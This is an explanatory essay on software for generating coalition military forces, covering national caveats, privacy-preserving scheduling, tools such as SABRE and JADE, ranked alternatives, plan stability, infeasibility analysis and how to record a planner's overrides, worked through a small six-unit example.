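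A planner could add a day to the arrival time of such units, but she would also need to know how likely approval is. Two Canadian generals who served in Kabul in the same period remembered this differently. One said that Ottawa almost always approved his requests, often immediately. The other, his subordinate, recalled that it approved about half of the requests to use special operations units.

### Planning with data that nations keep back

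Governments may withhold dates and stocks as well as caveats. CPlanT's designers expected this from relief agencies, armies and governments that would cooperate in a crisis but would not register everything they had with a central planner. Their system gives each participant a software agent and divides what the agent knows into three kinds:

- Public knowledge goes to everyone. It includes the participant's name, country, type of organisation and the services it offers.
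- Semi-private knowledge goes only to the other members of its alliance, a standing group that has agreed to share information. It includes how much of each resource is available, such as 50 nurses or 13 trucks.
- Private knowledge stays with the participant. It includes restrictions on partners, such as a refusal to work under a military leader.

When a request for help arrives, one agent acts as coordinator and looks for a solution within its own alliance, using the stocks it already knows about. It asks outsiders for offers only if the alliance cannot meet the request. Private restrictions never enter a central program, and the coordinator learns of them only through a refusal. The shared figures are approximate, so if a member's detailed answer conflicts with the coordinator's estimate, the coordinator corrects the estimate and tries again, much as Bang's analyst reruns his model after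 a nation objects.

Asking outsiders reveals information. The request shows that the coordinator is planning something and lacks a resource, and each unused offer shows what the bidder could have supplied. Pěchouček and colleagues measured this with 20 agents on an invented island, grouped in different ways:

| Number of alliances | Total messages | Messages to keep records current | Disclosures of private intent |
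|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 158 | 133 | 2 |
| 2 | 97 | 62 | 4 |
| 4 | 74 | 29 | 8 |
| 7 | 84 | 12 | 24 |
| 20 (every agent alone) | 280 | 0 | 136 |

A single alliance hid intentions best, but every member could see every other member's stocks. Four alliances needed the fewest messages. Deliveries were slower with more alliances, though the researchers found no effect on how much of the request the agents met. They concluded that the best number of alliances depends on how often an alliance has to ask for outside help.

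Secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic technique, lets several parties plan together by calculating a joint result while each keeps its inputs secret. Suppose three nations have 7, 4 and 9 transport aircraft free and want to reveal only the total. Each nation splits its number into three random parts that add up to that number when only the last two digits of the sum are kept. The first nation might use 52, 81 and 74, which add up to 207 and so give 07, or 7. It keeps one part and sends one to each of the other nations. Each nation then adds the parts it holds and announces the result. The last two digits of the sum of these three results give the total, 20. Scheduling also needs comparisons and multiplications, which require more exchanges between the parties but follow the same principle.

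*Privacy-Aware Adaptive Scheduling for Coalition Operations* (Myers, Lee and colleagues, 2019) applies the technique to scheduling aid deliveries by several nations after a natural disaster. They warn that private data can still leak through the process. For example, if the schedule never sends a nation's ship to the nearest port, that nation's partners may suspect a caveat. To limit such leaks, they estimate how much an observer could learn, using a method called quantitative information flow, and adjust the scheduling when the leak is too great. If a partner considers eight ready dates equally likely and the schedule rules out six, the partner's uncertainty falls from three bits to one, so two bits have leaked.

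Secrecy also makes the result harder for a human planner to check. If a unit is missing because of a date or caveat that only its government can read, the planner cannot tell whether the restriction still applies or the entry is out of date. She can ask the government, but it may have withheld the information to avoid explaining it.

### Who makes a rule hard or soft?

Someone has to decide whether the program may break each rule for a penalty. For some rules it is fairly clear who should decide. The commander set the date for the frigate, so the commander can decide that four days late is tolerable. The length of the voyage is a physical limit, so nobody can turn it into a preference. Only nation B can waive its ban on night patrols, so a headquarters has no right to ignore the ban even if it enters it as a soft constraint.

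The headquarters may still have a good reason to try. In the earlier example, dropping the ban raised the total from 19 to 24. If the staff make the ban soft with a penalty of 4, the program assigns B-infantry to the night patrols, for a net score of 20. With a penalty of 6, that assignment would score only 18, less than the 19 possible under the ban, so the program keeps B-infantry off the night patrols. By running the problem with and without the ban, the staff can see how much the ban lowers the total and take that figure to nation B to ask for an exception. It would be a mistake to issue the 20-point plan before nation B agrees.

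Making a rule a hard constraint is also a use of control, but a less visible one, because it removes options before anyone reviews the plan. An officer who approves the final selection can choose only among the options the rule's author left. An analyst who enters "prefers not to patrol at night" as a ban has in effect refused night patrols on the government's behalf. As Carrillo's drone example showed, a strong preference can have the same effect as a ban when units are scarce.

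How strict a rule is can also depend on who holds an office. Saideman and Auerswald trace the loosening of Canada's restrictions to General Rick Hillier's appointment as chief of the defence staff in 2005. After Canadian soldiers beat a prisoner to death in Somalia, his predecessor's team had concluded that it should avoid risk by controlling what troops did. Hillier had found such controls frustrating as a commander, and he gave officers in the field far more freedom. A constraint in a planning tool should therefore include the name of the authority that set it and the date it was last confirmed, so that a planner who wants to loosen it knows whom to ask.

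## Where can a planner step in?

People shape a force plan by writing the requirements, correcting the data, deciding which rules are hard and which are soft, ranking the goals and approving the result. *Supporting the Problem-Solving Loop* (2020), a paper on interactive optimisation tools, justifies involving people on the grounds that a mathematical model necessarily simplifies the real problem. A planner may know something the model leaves out, such as that a battalion has just lost its commander, and she needs some way to act on it.

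The table sets out nine control points in the order in which a plan normally reaches them, although staff often go back.

| Control point | What the person sees | What the action changes | Who decides | What becomes hard to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State requirements | The concept of operations | The lines the program tries to fill | Operational commander | The list, after nations have made offers against it |
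| Correct unit data | One unit's record | Whether and when that unit is eligible | The nation that owns the unit; staff can edit their own copy | Any plan built on the old record |
| Set weights | Criteria in order of importance | Which units the program prefers and which goals it gives up first | Planning staff, under higher guidance | Nothing until approval |
| Set minimum standards | The lowest acceptable value for each criterion | Which units the program considers at all | Plans officer, under higher guidance | Nothing until approval, though rejected units drop out of sight |
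| Pin or exclude units | Named units and requirements | One match, and whatever competes with it | Planning staff | Nothing until approval |
| Choose among alternatives | A few ranked options | Which option the staff develop | Planner or commander | Options that the staff have stopped developing |
| Edit the draft | The full list of matches | Single units, dates and destinations | Planning staff | Details that others already rely on, such as transport bookings |
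| Approve the plan | The finished plan, often in summary | Whether orders go out | Commander or political authorities | Movements already under way |
| Give national consent | The request to one nation | Whether its unit comes, and with what caveats | National government | The commander's authority, after the transfer |

### Requirements and data

Software can help even with the first step, turning a mission statement into a list of tasks. JADE, the Joint Assistant for Deployment and Execution, was an American planning system of the late 1990s that could do this. Mulvehill, Hyde and Rager (2001), in *Joint Assistant for Deployment and Execution (JADE)*, show a disaster relief order for which it listed search and rescue, humanitarian assistance and security for American forces in Honduras. A planner has to check such a list for omissions at this point, because an approver who later sees which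 units are assigned to which tasks has little chance of noticing that a task is missing.

A force requirement can go unfilled for a long time. Saideman (2017), in *what trump costs nato*, recalls that the Stabilisation Force in Bosnia still had unfilled requirements in 2001, six years after the mission began, although Bosnia was fairly safe by then. He explains that when a force generation conference leaves gaps, senior officers at SACEUR's headquarters telephone their counterparts in the member countries. If that fails, the Deputy SACEUR calls those countries' most senior officers. A planner with an unfilled requirement can wait for these calls to work or ask the commander to accept a later date or a smaller unit.

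The planner has less authority over unit data because each ally reports on its own forces under NATO's readiness process. She can question an entry and may be able to change her program's copy, but only the ally that reported the entry can say whether it is correct.

Checking data also takes time and resources. Hutchins, Kemple and colleagues (2009), in *Maritime Headquarters with Maritime Operations Center*, built these demands into an experiment with 24 officers at the US Naval Postgraduate School. Each team of six included two officers who had to assign more than 40 ships, aircraft and other assets to 23 future tasks. The experimenters deliberately gave them task requirements that were wrong by as much as 30%, and an on-screen flag showed which tasks had validated information.

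The planners had to request reconnaissance to correct a task's requirements. This took assets away from current operations and lowered the score of the teammates running them. Each request took about 20 minutes on average to answer. The answer could be worth having because an anti-submarine task that seemed to need two patrol aircraft, a destroyer and two submarines might turn out to need only the aircraft and one submarine.

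### SABRE: weights, standards and explanations

The best-documented case of the next two controls is SABRE, the Single Army Battlefield Requirements Evaluator, which the US Army's artificial intelligence centre developed. *SABRE* (Branley and Harris, 1995) describes how Forces Command in Atlanta used the system to choose units for overseas deployment in a national emergency. The system drew units only from the US Army, so no foreign government could withhold a unit or attach a caveat to it.

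The program compared units on 17 variables, each with two to eight possible values. The variables included the readiness of a unit's equipment, people and training, the region where it was based, the kind of mission it could perform and whether it was already deployed. Another variable, component, showed whether the unit belonged to the active Army, the National Guard or the Army Reserve.

By default, SABRE's rules ranked the variables by importance and gave each a weight. The user could override both, as well as the ranking of values within a variable, for example to prefer units based in Europe to units based in Korea. When the program could not satisfy all its constraints, the weights determined the order in which it relaxed them.

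A plans officer also set screening criteria, minimum acceptable values that acted as hard constraints. Branley and Harris illustrate the difference between weights and screening criteria with two versions of the guidance an officer might receive. If the guidance was "Reserve forces will not be used unless absolutely necessary," the officer could give component a higher weight than region, so that the program would choose a unit from the wrong region over a reserve unit. If it was "Do not use Reserve forces under any circumstances," he could set the minimum for component to "Active Army," and the program would not consider any reserve unit.

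The officer had to translate a sentence of policy into a setting. The policy came from the national leadership, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, commanders at various levels or standing procedures.

SABRE first used rules of thumb to discard unsuitable units and find requirements it obviously could not fill. It then scored every remaining candidate. When it could not fill the whole list, it gave a near-English explanation of which variables had affected the result most and how the user might relax them. The user could loosen one on the screen and continue the computation to estimate the new result. For example, a planner who sees that the region setting is blocking 40 transport companies knows which setting to question and whose guidance it came from.

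Branley and Harris timed two runs on a pool of 8,025 units and a list of 1,825 requirements. Starting from scratch, SABRE filled 1,629 requirements in 258 seconds. When it could keep any unit already in the force that met the criteria, it filled 1,750 in 17 seconds, 1,627 of them with existing units. Keeping those units amounts to pinning them in bulk, provided each still meets the criteria.

Before SABRE, the job took 19 or more people up to nine days. Users reported doing it in nine hours in a May 1993 exercise. That August, the developers trained 19 people, many of them unfamiliar with computers, for a two-week exercise, and all managed to source forces. Forces Command then appointed a single "SABRE operator", who could often source a large force with little help and called in experts for the more subjective trade-offs.

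The developers reported these gains themselves, and the figures measure only speed. Nobody had formally validated the algorithm, though officers who knew the work had checked it informally and found that it could at least reproduce the manual process. The change also left fewer people looking at the matches. One of 19 staff might happen to know that a battalion had just come home, but a lone operator would depend much more on the database.

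### Start loose or start strict

People could use SABRE in two ways. The developers recommended setting no screening criteria and letting the program find the best units it could from its default rules. Users could instead set very high standards, see how few requirements the program could fill, and then relax the standards by hand in repeated rounds. Filling a few hundred requirements this way could take nine or ten rounds.

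Some users preferred the slow method because they could inspect the results at each round. Cummings and Bruni, in *Human-Automation Collaboration in Complex Multivariate Resource Allocation Decision Support Systems*, describe a range of collaboration from automation-centric to human-centric, and SABRE let its users work near either end. Even ten runs as slow as the 258-second one would take only 43 minutes of computing, so users probably spent most of the extra time reading results and deciding what to relax.

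Starting with strict criteria gives the planner more control, because she decides on every concession. If she has to lower the standard herself before the program can use reserve units, she knows she is about to use reservists and can check the guidance first. When the program selects them on its own, she finds out only afterwards, and only if she reads the explanation. The drawback is that the order of her concessions affects the plan. If she relaxes training standards in round three, she may fill a line with a poorly trained unit when relaxing the region requirement in round four would have found a good one.

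Neither method helps if the data are wrong. The users took two years to conclude that an automated solution was feasible, mainly because they considered the military databases unreliable and incomplete. SABRE loaded its data from files copied from several mainframe systems and kept it all in memory, so correcting a unit's record at the source would not have changed SABRE's answer until the next load.

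### Several packages instead of one

A ranked list of solutions lets a planner compare alternatives instead of only accepting or disputing a single answer. Han, Bui and colleagues (2013), in *Optimization-Based Decision Support Software for a Team-In-The-Loop Experiment*, produced such lists by combining integer programming with an extended version of Murty's algorithm, which finds the second-best solution, the third-best and so on without listing every possible solution.

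The method works by dividing up whatever the best solution leaves. In the earlier example with six units, the best plan sent A-infantry, B-helicopter and C-engineers, for 19 points. Any other plan must fall into exactly one of three groups:

| Group | Best plan in the group | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Without A-infantry | B-helicopter and A-engineers | 15 |
| With A-infantry, without B-helicopter | A-infantry and C-engineers | 11 |
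| With A-infantry and B-helicopter, without C-engineers | A-infantry and B-helicopter | 14 |

The second-best plan overall is therefore the one with 15 points. To find the third-best, the program divides the first group in the same way, compares the results with the 14 and 11 it already has, and picks the 14-point plan.

Ranking by score can also produce options that are nearly the same. In this list, the 14-point plan is just the best plan without the engineers, so it gives the planner no real alternative. A tool could require each option to differ from the others by some minimum number of units, but the options would then no longer be the highest-scoring ones.

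The software of Han and colleagues supported the same 2009 experiment in which planners had to use reconnaissance to get better information. *Optimization-based decision support algorithms for a team-in-the-loop planning experiment* (Bui, Han and colleagues, 2009) had described an earlier version. A planner picked one task and struck out any unavailable assets. The tool then offered up to three or four packages, ranked by how accurately each would carry out the task, and indicated where a package had more capability than the task needed. Because the packages covered one task at a time, this information helped a planner see when she could accept a slightly less accurate package to save a destroyer for another task. She could not have seen this from the accuracy score alone.

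The four teams' plans scored between 75 and 87. *Maritime Operations Centers with Integrated and Isolated Planning Teams* (Hutchins, Kemple and colleagues, 2010) reports that the experimenters had adjusted the tasks beforehand so that a plan could reach at least 85% accuracy. The two teams with a separate reconnaissance cell made better plans than the other two. Every team had the ranked packages, so the experiment cannot show whether choosing from three packages leads to better decisions than receiving a single recommendation.

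*Optimization-Based Decision Support Software for a Team-in-the-Loop Experiment* (Han, Mishra and colleagues, 2014) describes a later tool in which the planner gives her judgement earlier. She states how accurately she wants each task done, and the program minimises the gap between her targets and the expected results. Its faster method took less than ten seconds on the scenarios tested, so she could try several sets of targets in a few minutes.

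In *Posture and Sustainment Optimization Under Adversarial Uncertainty*, Norris, Lee and colleagues (2026) also propose ranked options, in this case for placing aircraft, munitions and support at bases before a conflict. Their system would show a commander's battle manager three placements by default, each with a reason in plain language. In their example, one placement concentrates forces at Kadena and Andersen but is vulnerable if the adversary observes it. Another also uses Diego Garcia, but its expected efficiency is 8% lower in the benign scenario. They tested the optimiser only in simulation, so no one has yet used it to choose a real placement.

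All three placements depend on the weights the staff gave the scenarios. The optimiser multiplies a base's value by one minus the threat to it, then takes the weighted average across the scenarios. Suppose base A is worth 10 and base B is worth 8. In a calm scenario, the threat is 10% at both bases. In an attack, it rises to 50% at A and stays at 10% at B. If the attack has weight w, A scores 9 − 4w and B scores 7.2, so the optimiser chooses B when w is above 0.45. If one intelligence officer put the chance of an attack at 40% and another put it at 50%, the first estimate would send the aircraft to A and the second would send them to B.

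Norris and colleagues try to expose this dependence. If the result varies too much with the choice of scenarios, the system alerts the battle manager and suggests collecting more intelligence before committing forces. A warning is sensible at this point because forces are slow and expensive to move again.

### Editing an old plan

JADE gave its users a different starting point for a draft, a library of earlier deployment plans that they reached through ForMAT, the Force Management and Analysis Tool. ForMAT divided the plans into force modules, each typically a group of combat units with their support, and sometimes with supplies for at least 30 days. Mulvehill and Caroli reported in *JADE* that the library held 33 plans and 431 modules in 1999.

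The planner described the mission, and ForMAT searched for modules with matching labels, such as "humanitarian" or "airlift". She then dragged a module onto a map to add it to the new plan. A second program, Prodigy, suggested changes. For hurricane relief in Honduras, it might suggest changing the port of arrival and the destination to places in or near Honduras, and adding a module for temporary bridges. She could accept, reject or ignore each suggestion, and accepting one could start a search for suitable forces.

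Prodigy could have generated the whole deployment plan, but its developers restricted it to suggestions and left the user with the "ultimate decision" about what went where and when. Prodigy drew on the reasons behind earlier plans as well as their contents. *Rationale-Supported Mixed-Initiative Case-Based Planning* (Veloso, Mulvehill and Cox, 1997) describes how users linked objectives to a plan so that the system could store the reasons and use them when adapting the plan. If a previous plan included a port-opening unit because a storm had wrecked the harbour, the next planner can use that reason to decide whether she needs one too.

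With JADE, a planner could build a preliminary plan in under an hour instead of days or weeks. Its developers called the result an 80% solution, so the planner still had to find and fix the rest. She could also change the plan before anyone had picked real units, because early entries might list only a type, such as "fighter aircraft", which staff later replaced with named units. Changing the type at that stage is much easier than releasing a squadron that has started to pack.

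Mulvehill and colleagues report that the idea of reusing old plans puzzled many JADE users, and that planners made poor use of the labels when they searched. At a large American military experiment in 2000, evaluators rated JADE technically ready for use, but the warfighters' rating and the overall rating were both inconclusive. JADE did prove useful as an editor in a December 1999 exercise. A trained operator aboard a Navy ship used it to edit the deployment plan when the other deployment tools had a problem.

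### Approving the result

Approval is the control with the most formal authority within the headquarters, but it comes when the least time is left. A commander who spent one minute on each of the 1,629 matches in SABRE's from-scratch run would need about 27 hours, so in practice he will read a summary and ask about a few lines.

The commander can also reject a plan without knowing what went wrong. In the six-unit example, suppose an analyst multiplies all the engineers' scores by four because the commander has said engineers matter most. The plan that fills all three requirements now scores 6 + 8 + 20 = 34. The plan that has nation A's better engineers but no night patrols scores 8 + 28 = 36, so the program chooses it. The commander sees an empty line where the patrols should be and sends the plan back, but unless somebody shows him the weights, he may blame a shortage of infantry.

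The analyst had the opposite difficulty, because she could change the whole plan with one number but had to choose it before seeing a plan. Doubling the engineers' scores would not have changed the selection, and she could not have known that it would change at a multiplier just above three without working it out or running the program. Early controls have wide effects that are hard to foresee. At approval, a planner can see the effects but may have no time to look for a better plan. SABRE's explanations and repeated rounds solved part of this problem by letting planners go back to the weights after seeing a draft.

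Norris and colleagues also describe an automated mode, in which the system executes the top-ranked placement without approval, within hard limits on base capacity and overflight. Whoever sets the scenario weights and those limits then makes the final human decision, perhaps weeks before the system chooses a placement and without knowing that their decision is final.

### National consent

In a coalition, national authorities may approve the plan instead of the commander. *Training the Crisis Action Planning Process Using the DSSCO Toolset* (Quinn, Heacox and colleagues, 2002) describes a planning tool for coalitions under the US Pacific Command. The coalition's national authorities step in twice. They first select one of several courses of action submitted by the supported commander. The commander's staff turn only that one into a detailed order, and the national authorities then decide whether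 to execute it, put it on hold or cancel it.

The tool recorded which planner had entered each piece of information, and when, so a government that objected to an assumption could trace its source. But the tool's links to the national authorities were inactive and for information only. Those authorities made their decisions outside the software, and planners received them as formal orders.

Bang's review steps let a nation object earlier, while the analyst can still rerun the model, but the binding decision comes late. In the European Union's procedure, according to the Council of the EU, force generation ends when the contributing nation transfers authority over its forces to the operation or mission commander. In NATO's procedure, a nation's FORCEPREP message may add a caveat that was not in its offer at the conference. The staff then have to return to the unit's record after they have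 already built the rest of the plan around that unit.

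## What happens to the plan after an override?

The 19-point plan in the six-unit example sends nation A's infantry, nation B's medical helicopters and nation C's engineers. Suppose a planner hears that the bridging equipment of nation C's engineers is in the workshop until day 30, so she pins nation A's engineers to requirement E. The tool can respond in three ways.

The system can make that one change and leave the other lines alone. The draft would then list A-infantry, B-helicopter and A-engineers, for 21 points. This looks better than the old plan, but it uses two units from nation A, which will send only one. The staff may not notice until nation A objects.

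It can also repair the lines the change broke. *Interactive Timetabling* (2001) describes a solver that does this. After a user edits the timetable, the solver removes every activity that now breaks a rule and continues from what is left, keeping each version as close as possible to the last. In the force plan, this method would remove C-engineers and A-infantry, keep B-helicopter and look for another infantry battalion. The only other one is B-infantry, which may not patrol at night, so P stays empty and the plan scores 15.

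The planning software can also solve the whole problem again, with the pin as an extra hard constraint. In this small example, the result is the same 15-point plan. In a plan with hundreds of lines, solving again may also move units that have nothing to do with engineers, because many selections can have almost the same score.

### Stability against score

Each changed line creates work that the score leaves out. The staff may have to tell a government that they no longer need its battalion, rebook a ship and check other lines again. In *Plan stability* (2006), Fox, Gerevini and colleagues compared repairing a plan with replanning. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) reports that as little as 15–20% of the original plan survived replanning in those experiments.

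Newer tests mostly use travel itineraries, where the benefit of repair depends on what has changed. In *When Local Guarantees Do Not Compose* (2026), a trip planner that started from the old itinerary after an attraction closed kept 81% of it, compared with 35% when it started from scratch. In another of the paper's comparisons, the figures were 68% and 67%. When several things go wrong at once, full replanning can find workable plans that repair misses. *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (2026) therefore puts feasibility first, because keeping old commitments does not make up for a plan that cannot work. The 21-point draft above, for example, keeps two of its three lines but still fails.

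A planner can build a preference for stability into the score. If x_old(u,r) is the old plan's value for each pair of unit and requirement, the program solves:

maximise Σ s(u,r) · x(u,r) − λ Σ |x(u,r) − x_old(u,r)|

The second sum counts the assignments that the new plan adds or removes, so swapping one unit for another counts as two changes. λ is the penalty for each change, in points. Because the old values are known, each term is x where the old value was 0 and 1 − x where it was 1, so an ordinary solver can handle the formula.

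To see the effect, set the pin aside and suppose that nation B lifts its caveat after the staff have circulated the 19-point plan.

| New plan | Score | Changes | Score after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old plan | 19 | 0 | 19 |
| Swap A-infantry for B-infantry | 22 | 2 | 22 − 2λ |
| Swap the infantry and the engineers | 24 | 4 | 24 − 4λ |

If λ is below 1, the program makes both swaps. Between 1 and 1.5 it changes only the infantry, and above 1.5 it changes nothing, so nation B's concession has no effect on the plan. *A Variational Quantum Algorithm for Multi-Skill Project Scheduling* (2026) includes a penalty of this kind and advises a weight low enough to let work move when necessary but high enough to keep the calendar stable. The user still has to choose the number, and the paper's experiments ran without the penalty.

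Another method is to cap the number of changes at k and solve for several values of k. Abdellaoui, Benabbou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to recover*, did this for trucks that carry logs from Canadian forests to mills. Almost every week, events such as road closures or breakdowns spoiled part of the plan. The dispatchers wanted the program to offer several recovery plans rather than prescribe one. The plans were to range from the most stable to the cheapest, so that dispatchers could choose according to how serious the disruption was and how much of the week remained. In the table above, caps of 0, 2 and 4 changes would give a force planner a similar choice among plans that score 19, 22 and 24 points.

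Neither method should change decisions that have already been carried out. Abdellaoui and colleagues hold all such decisions fixed for the trucks, and a force planner would have to do the same for a battalion that has sailed.

### Five ways out of one conflict

With the pin back in place, the best plan leaves nobody to patrol at night. If the commander insists on a battalion for P, the staff change its limit from "at most one" unit to "exactly one", and the program finds no plan at all. Four things conflict:

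- the pin, which takes nation A's only place
- nation A's limit of one unit, which keeps its infantry at home
- nation B's caveat, which rules out the only other battalion
- requirement P, which needs a battalion that can patrol at night

Relaxing any one of them produces a plan, and there are two ways to relax the last.

| Way out | Units sent | Score | Old lines kept | Who can decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
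| Drop the pin | A-infantry, B-helicopter, C-engineers | 19 | 3 of 3 | The planner |
| Nation A sends a second unit | A-infantry, B-helicopter, A-engineers | 21 | 2 of 3 | Nation A's government |
| Nation B lifts its caveat | B-infantry, B-helicopter, A-engineers | 24 | 1 of 3 | Nation B's government |
| P no longer includes night patrols | B-infantry, B-helicopter, A-engineers | 24 | 1 of 3 | The operational commander |
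| Leave P empty | B-helicopter, A-engineers | 15 | 1 of 3 | Whoever approves a plan with that gap |

The planner can make only the first change on her own authority. A tool that automatically chose the highest-scoring repair would pick a 24-point plan, and would either waive another country's caveat or rewrite the commander's requirement to get it. She can take those options to the people concerned, but until they agree she has a 19-point plan. Even that score assumes that nation C's engineers can do the job, which she doubted in the first place.

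The two 24-point plans send the same units but lead to different operations. Nation B's infantry patrols at night if the nation lifts its caveat, but there are no night patrols if the commander drops the condition instead. B-infantry is worth 9 points in either case, so a planner who compared only totals would miss the difference.

A tool can also mislead if it reports only one way to fix an impossible request. An earlier version of the trip planner in *When Local Guarantees Do Not Compose* suggested only a bigger budget, which covered 62% of the kinds of change that would have worked. The newer version also looks for the smallest change in the trip's length or month, and it found every kind of change that an exhaustive search confirmed would work.

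### How a solver finds the conflict

The four conflicting items form an irreducible infeasible subset (IIS), a set of constraints that no plan can satisfy together, although a plan can satisfy the rest if any one is removed. A simple way to find an IIS is to start with all the constraints and remove them one at a time. A constraint goes back in if removing it makes a plan possible. Otherwise, it was not needed for the conflict and stays out.

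| Constraint removed | Does a plan exist? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| H needs a helicopter unit | no | leave it out |
| C-helicopter arrives too late | no | leave it out |
| A-engineers pinned to E | yes | put it back |
| Nation A sends one unit | yes | put it back |
| Nation B's infantry does not patrol at night | yes | put it back |
| P needs a battalion for night patrols | yes | put it back |

The method needs one check per constraint, and each check may be a hard problem. Gurobi's *Infeasibility Analysis*, in the manual for a commercial solver, warns that the search can take a lot of computation when variables must be whole numbers. Khan (2026), in *Why Not?*, used the method to explain why a satellite schedule had left out certain image requests. Each explanation took 0.18 seconds with 25 requests and 11.3 seconds with 200. That is acceptable for a planner with one question, but explaining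 every rejection in the largest case took 14 minutes.

A problem can also contain several conflicts, and Gurobi's *GRBcomputeIIS* notes that the one the solver returns may not be the smallest. Suppose nation B, like nation A, would send only one unit. The first conflict remains, and a second appears because B-infantry and B-helicopter cannot both come and C-helicopter would arrive too late to replace B-helicopter. If the staff saw only the first conflict, they might spend a week persuading nation B to lift its caveat and then find there was still no plan.

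A working correction must remove at least one item from every conflict. Dropping the pin does this, and so does allowing a second unit from nation A, because the pin and the limit on nation A's units are both part of each conflict. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues use this relation in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) to calculate all the minimal corrections from the conflicts. The lists can be long. A test problem with only 19 goals had 224 conflicts and 313 minimal corrections, so a tool has to choose which to show.

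Khan considers only settings that the operator controls, assigns a penalty to each change and looks for the workable set of changes with the lowest total penalty. The tool then solves the full problem again to confirm the result. SABRE could suggest which settings to relax, but a coalition tool would also have to check the authority recorded with each constraint and present any change outside the planner's authority as a request to make.

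### Answering "why not this unit?"

A planner who is shown C-engineers may ask why the program didn't choose A-engineers. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, turn such a question into constraints. They force in the option the user asked about, exclude the one the program chose, and add a condition that the new plan must score at least as well as the old one. They then look for an IIS, with three possible results:

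- There is no conflict, so the user's alternative is just as good.
- The conflict includes the condition on the score, so the alternative is possible but worse.
- The conflict does not include that condition, so the alternative is impossible under the current rules.

Whether a planner can choose A-engineers depends on how the staff wrote requirement P. If P may stay empty, the planner can choose them, but the plan loses four points and the night patrols. If the program must fill P, choosing them is impossible. A planner who is told that a choice is impossible should therefore ask which constraints rule it out, because one of them may be a choice that a colleague made that morning.

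Explanations that do not come from the solver can be wrong. Khan compared his method with one that inspected the finished schedule and named a likely obstacle. For two of the seven requests that could not fit, the inspection method named an obstacle that was not decisive. Three of the seven had two causes acting together, and the method missed one of them each time. In the force plan, a similar mistake would be to blame nation A's limit without mentioning nation B's caveat. Khan built the single test case to contain such combinations, so the error rates may not hold elsewhere.

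Putting the solver's answer into words can also introduce errors. Lera-Leri and colleagues gave a language model the solver's reasons and asked it to explain them. When the reasons came as a plain list, the explanations mentioned 64% of them in one type of problem and 69% in another. Showing the model how the reasons were connected raised these figures to 84% and 85%. In a conflict between four authorities, one missing reason could mean the planner never contacts the government that could solve her problem.

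### Do explanations help people revise a plan?

Neither Khan nor Lera-Leri and colleagues tested their explanations on users. Fouilhé and colleagues tested theirs on 131 people recruited online, who had 15 minutes to plan a family's afternoon. Not all the activities could fit, and participants earned a bonus for a high score. One group put questions to a language model in a chat, and the other chose questions from a fixed list and received standard answers. Both sets of answers were based on the same calculated conflicts.

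People rated the chat as more helpful than the list, but their scores did not differ significantly, averaging 20.8 with the chat and 20.5 with the list out of a possible 27. Those who asked the chat more questions tended to score higher, though this may be because keener participants both asked more and scored better. The study had no group without explanations because an earlier study had found that explaining conflicts was better than not explaining them. The results are good evidence that people like to ask questions in their own words, but they only weakly support the claim that doing so improves their plans.

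Leigh, Letsios and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to a force planner's work in *Argumentation for Explainable Workforce Optimisation (with Appendix)*. They asked 28 employees of Terranova, a company that makes software for utilities, to revise schedules that assigned jobs to workers. Each person did half the problems by hand and half with a tool that explained what was wrong with a schedule and suggested changes. With the tool, accuracy was 74% and the median time per question was 71 seconds, compared with 54% and 368 seconds by hand.

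These gains are large, but the study cannot separate the effects of the explanations from those of the suggestions. The researchers also counted a schedule as correct if it passed the tool's own checks, which probably favoured people who had the tool. In the hardest problem, a job needed two instruments that were assigned to different workers. The tool kept moving the job in a loop, when the solution was to move an instrument, and only 29% of respondents found a correct schedule.

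### Keeping the override in force

Planners will rerun the program many times as dates and offers change, and a later run can undo an override without anyone deciding to. If a planner types A-engineers into the finished draft but doesn't pin that choice in the program's input, the next run brings back C-engineers. A correction to a local copy of the data is also lost when a fresh copy overwrites it.

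The program may also drop a pin that is stored as a soft constraint. If the penalty for breaking the pin is 3, the original plan scores 19 − 3 = 16, which beats the 15 points of the pinned plan with P empty, so the program drops the pin. If the penalty is 5, the original plan scores only 14 and the program keeps the pin. The planner may have thought she was giving an order, but the tool recorded it as a preference.

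A scheduling program may override a planner's pin even when the pin is a hard constraint. *The ASP-based Nurse Scheduling System at the University of Yamanashi Hospital* (Nabeshima, Banbara and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheduler on trial in six wards, where head nurses adjust the program's output. It treats nurses' requested shifts mainly as hard constraints. But staff shortages often make a full schedule impossible, so the system has a switch that allows it to break hard constraints at a penalty. This is sensible for a ward that must have a schedule. In a coalition, a single switch of this kind would treat a planner's pin and a government's caveat alike, so the program could break either.

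Pins can also fail because of the order in which a program runs its steps. Before it builds the problem, Khan's scheduler removes requests that miss their deadline. If a force planning tool did the same and A-engineers slipped from day 14 to day 16, the pin would refer to a choice that no longer existed. The tool should report this, but a carelessly written one might skip the pin without reporting it.

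A record of each override would let the tool check for all these failures after every run. For the engineers, it might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | A-engineers pinned to E, as a hard constraint |
| Made by | Name, post and time |
| Reason and source | C-engineers' bridging equipment in the workshop until day 30, according to nation C's liaison officer |
| Effect at the time | Score fell from 19 to 15; A-infantry left the plan and P became empty |
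| Requests outstanding | Second unit from nation A; exception to nation B's caveat |
| Review when | Nation C reports on the equipment, or another nation offers engineers |

Fouilhé and colleagues' platform has part of this. It saves each step with the goals the user imposed and the resulting plan, and a user can lock a goal so that every later step enforces it. But the saved step does not include a reason, and without one nobody can tell when an override is out of date. If nation C repairs its equipment early, the pin will still keep A-infantry at home for no purpose.

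Writing down the reason may also show that the planner chose the wrong kind of override. Her information was about C-engineers, so excluding that company would have matched it better than pinning A-engineers. If a fourth nation then offered a good engineer company, the program could choose it, give nation A's place back to the infantry and fill all three lines.

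## Should the tool warn or block a planner who breaks a rule?

A solver keeps to its hard constraints, but a planner who edits the draft by hand can type in any match she likes. In the six-unit example, she might put nation B's infantry on the night patrols because it scores 9 and nation A's scores only 6. Perhaps she has forgotten nation B's caveat, or hopes that nation B will make an exception. The tool can respond in four ways:

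- show a warning that she can dismiss
- show a warning and require a written reason before she continues
- hold the change until a second person approves it
- block the change

Researchers have tested advice and enforcement with people planning for coalitions, and more evidence comes from hospitals.

### Advice or enforcement

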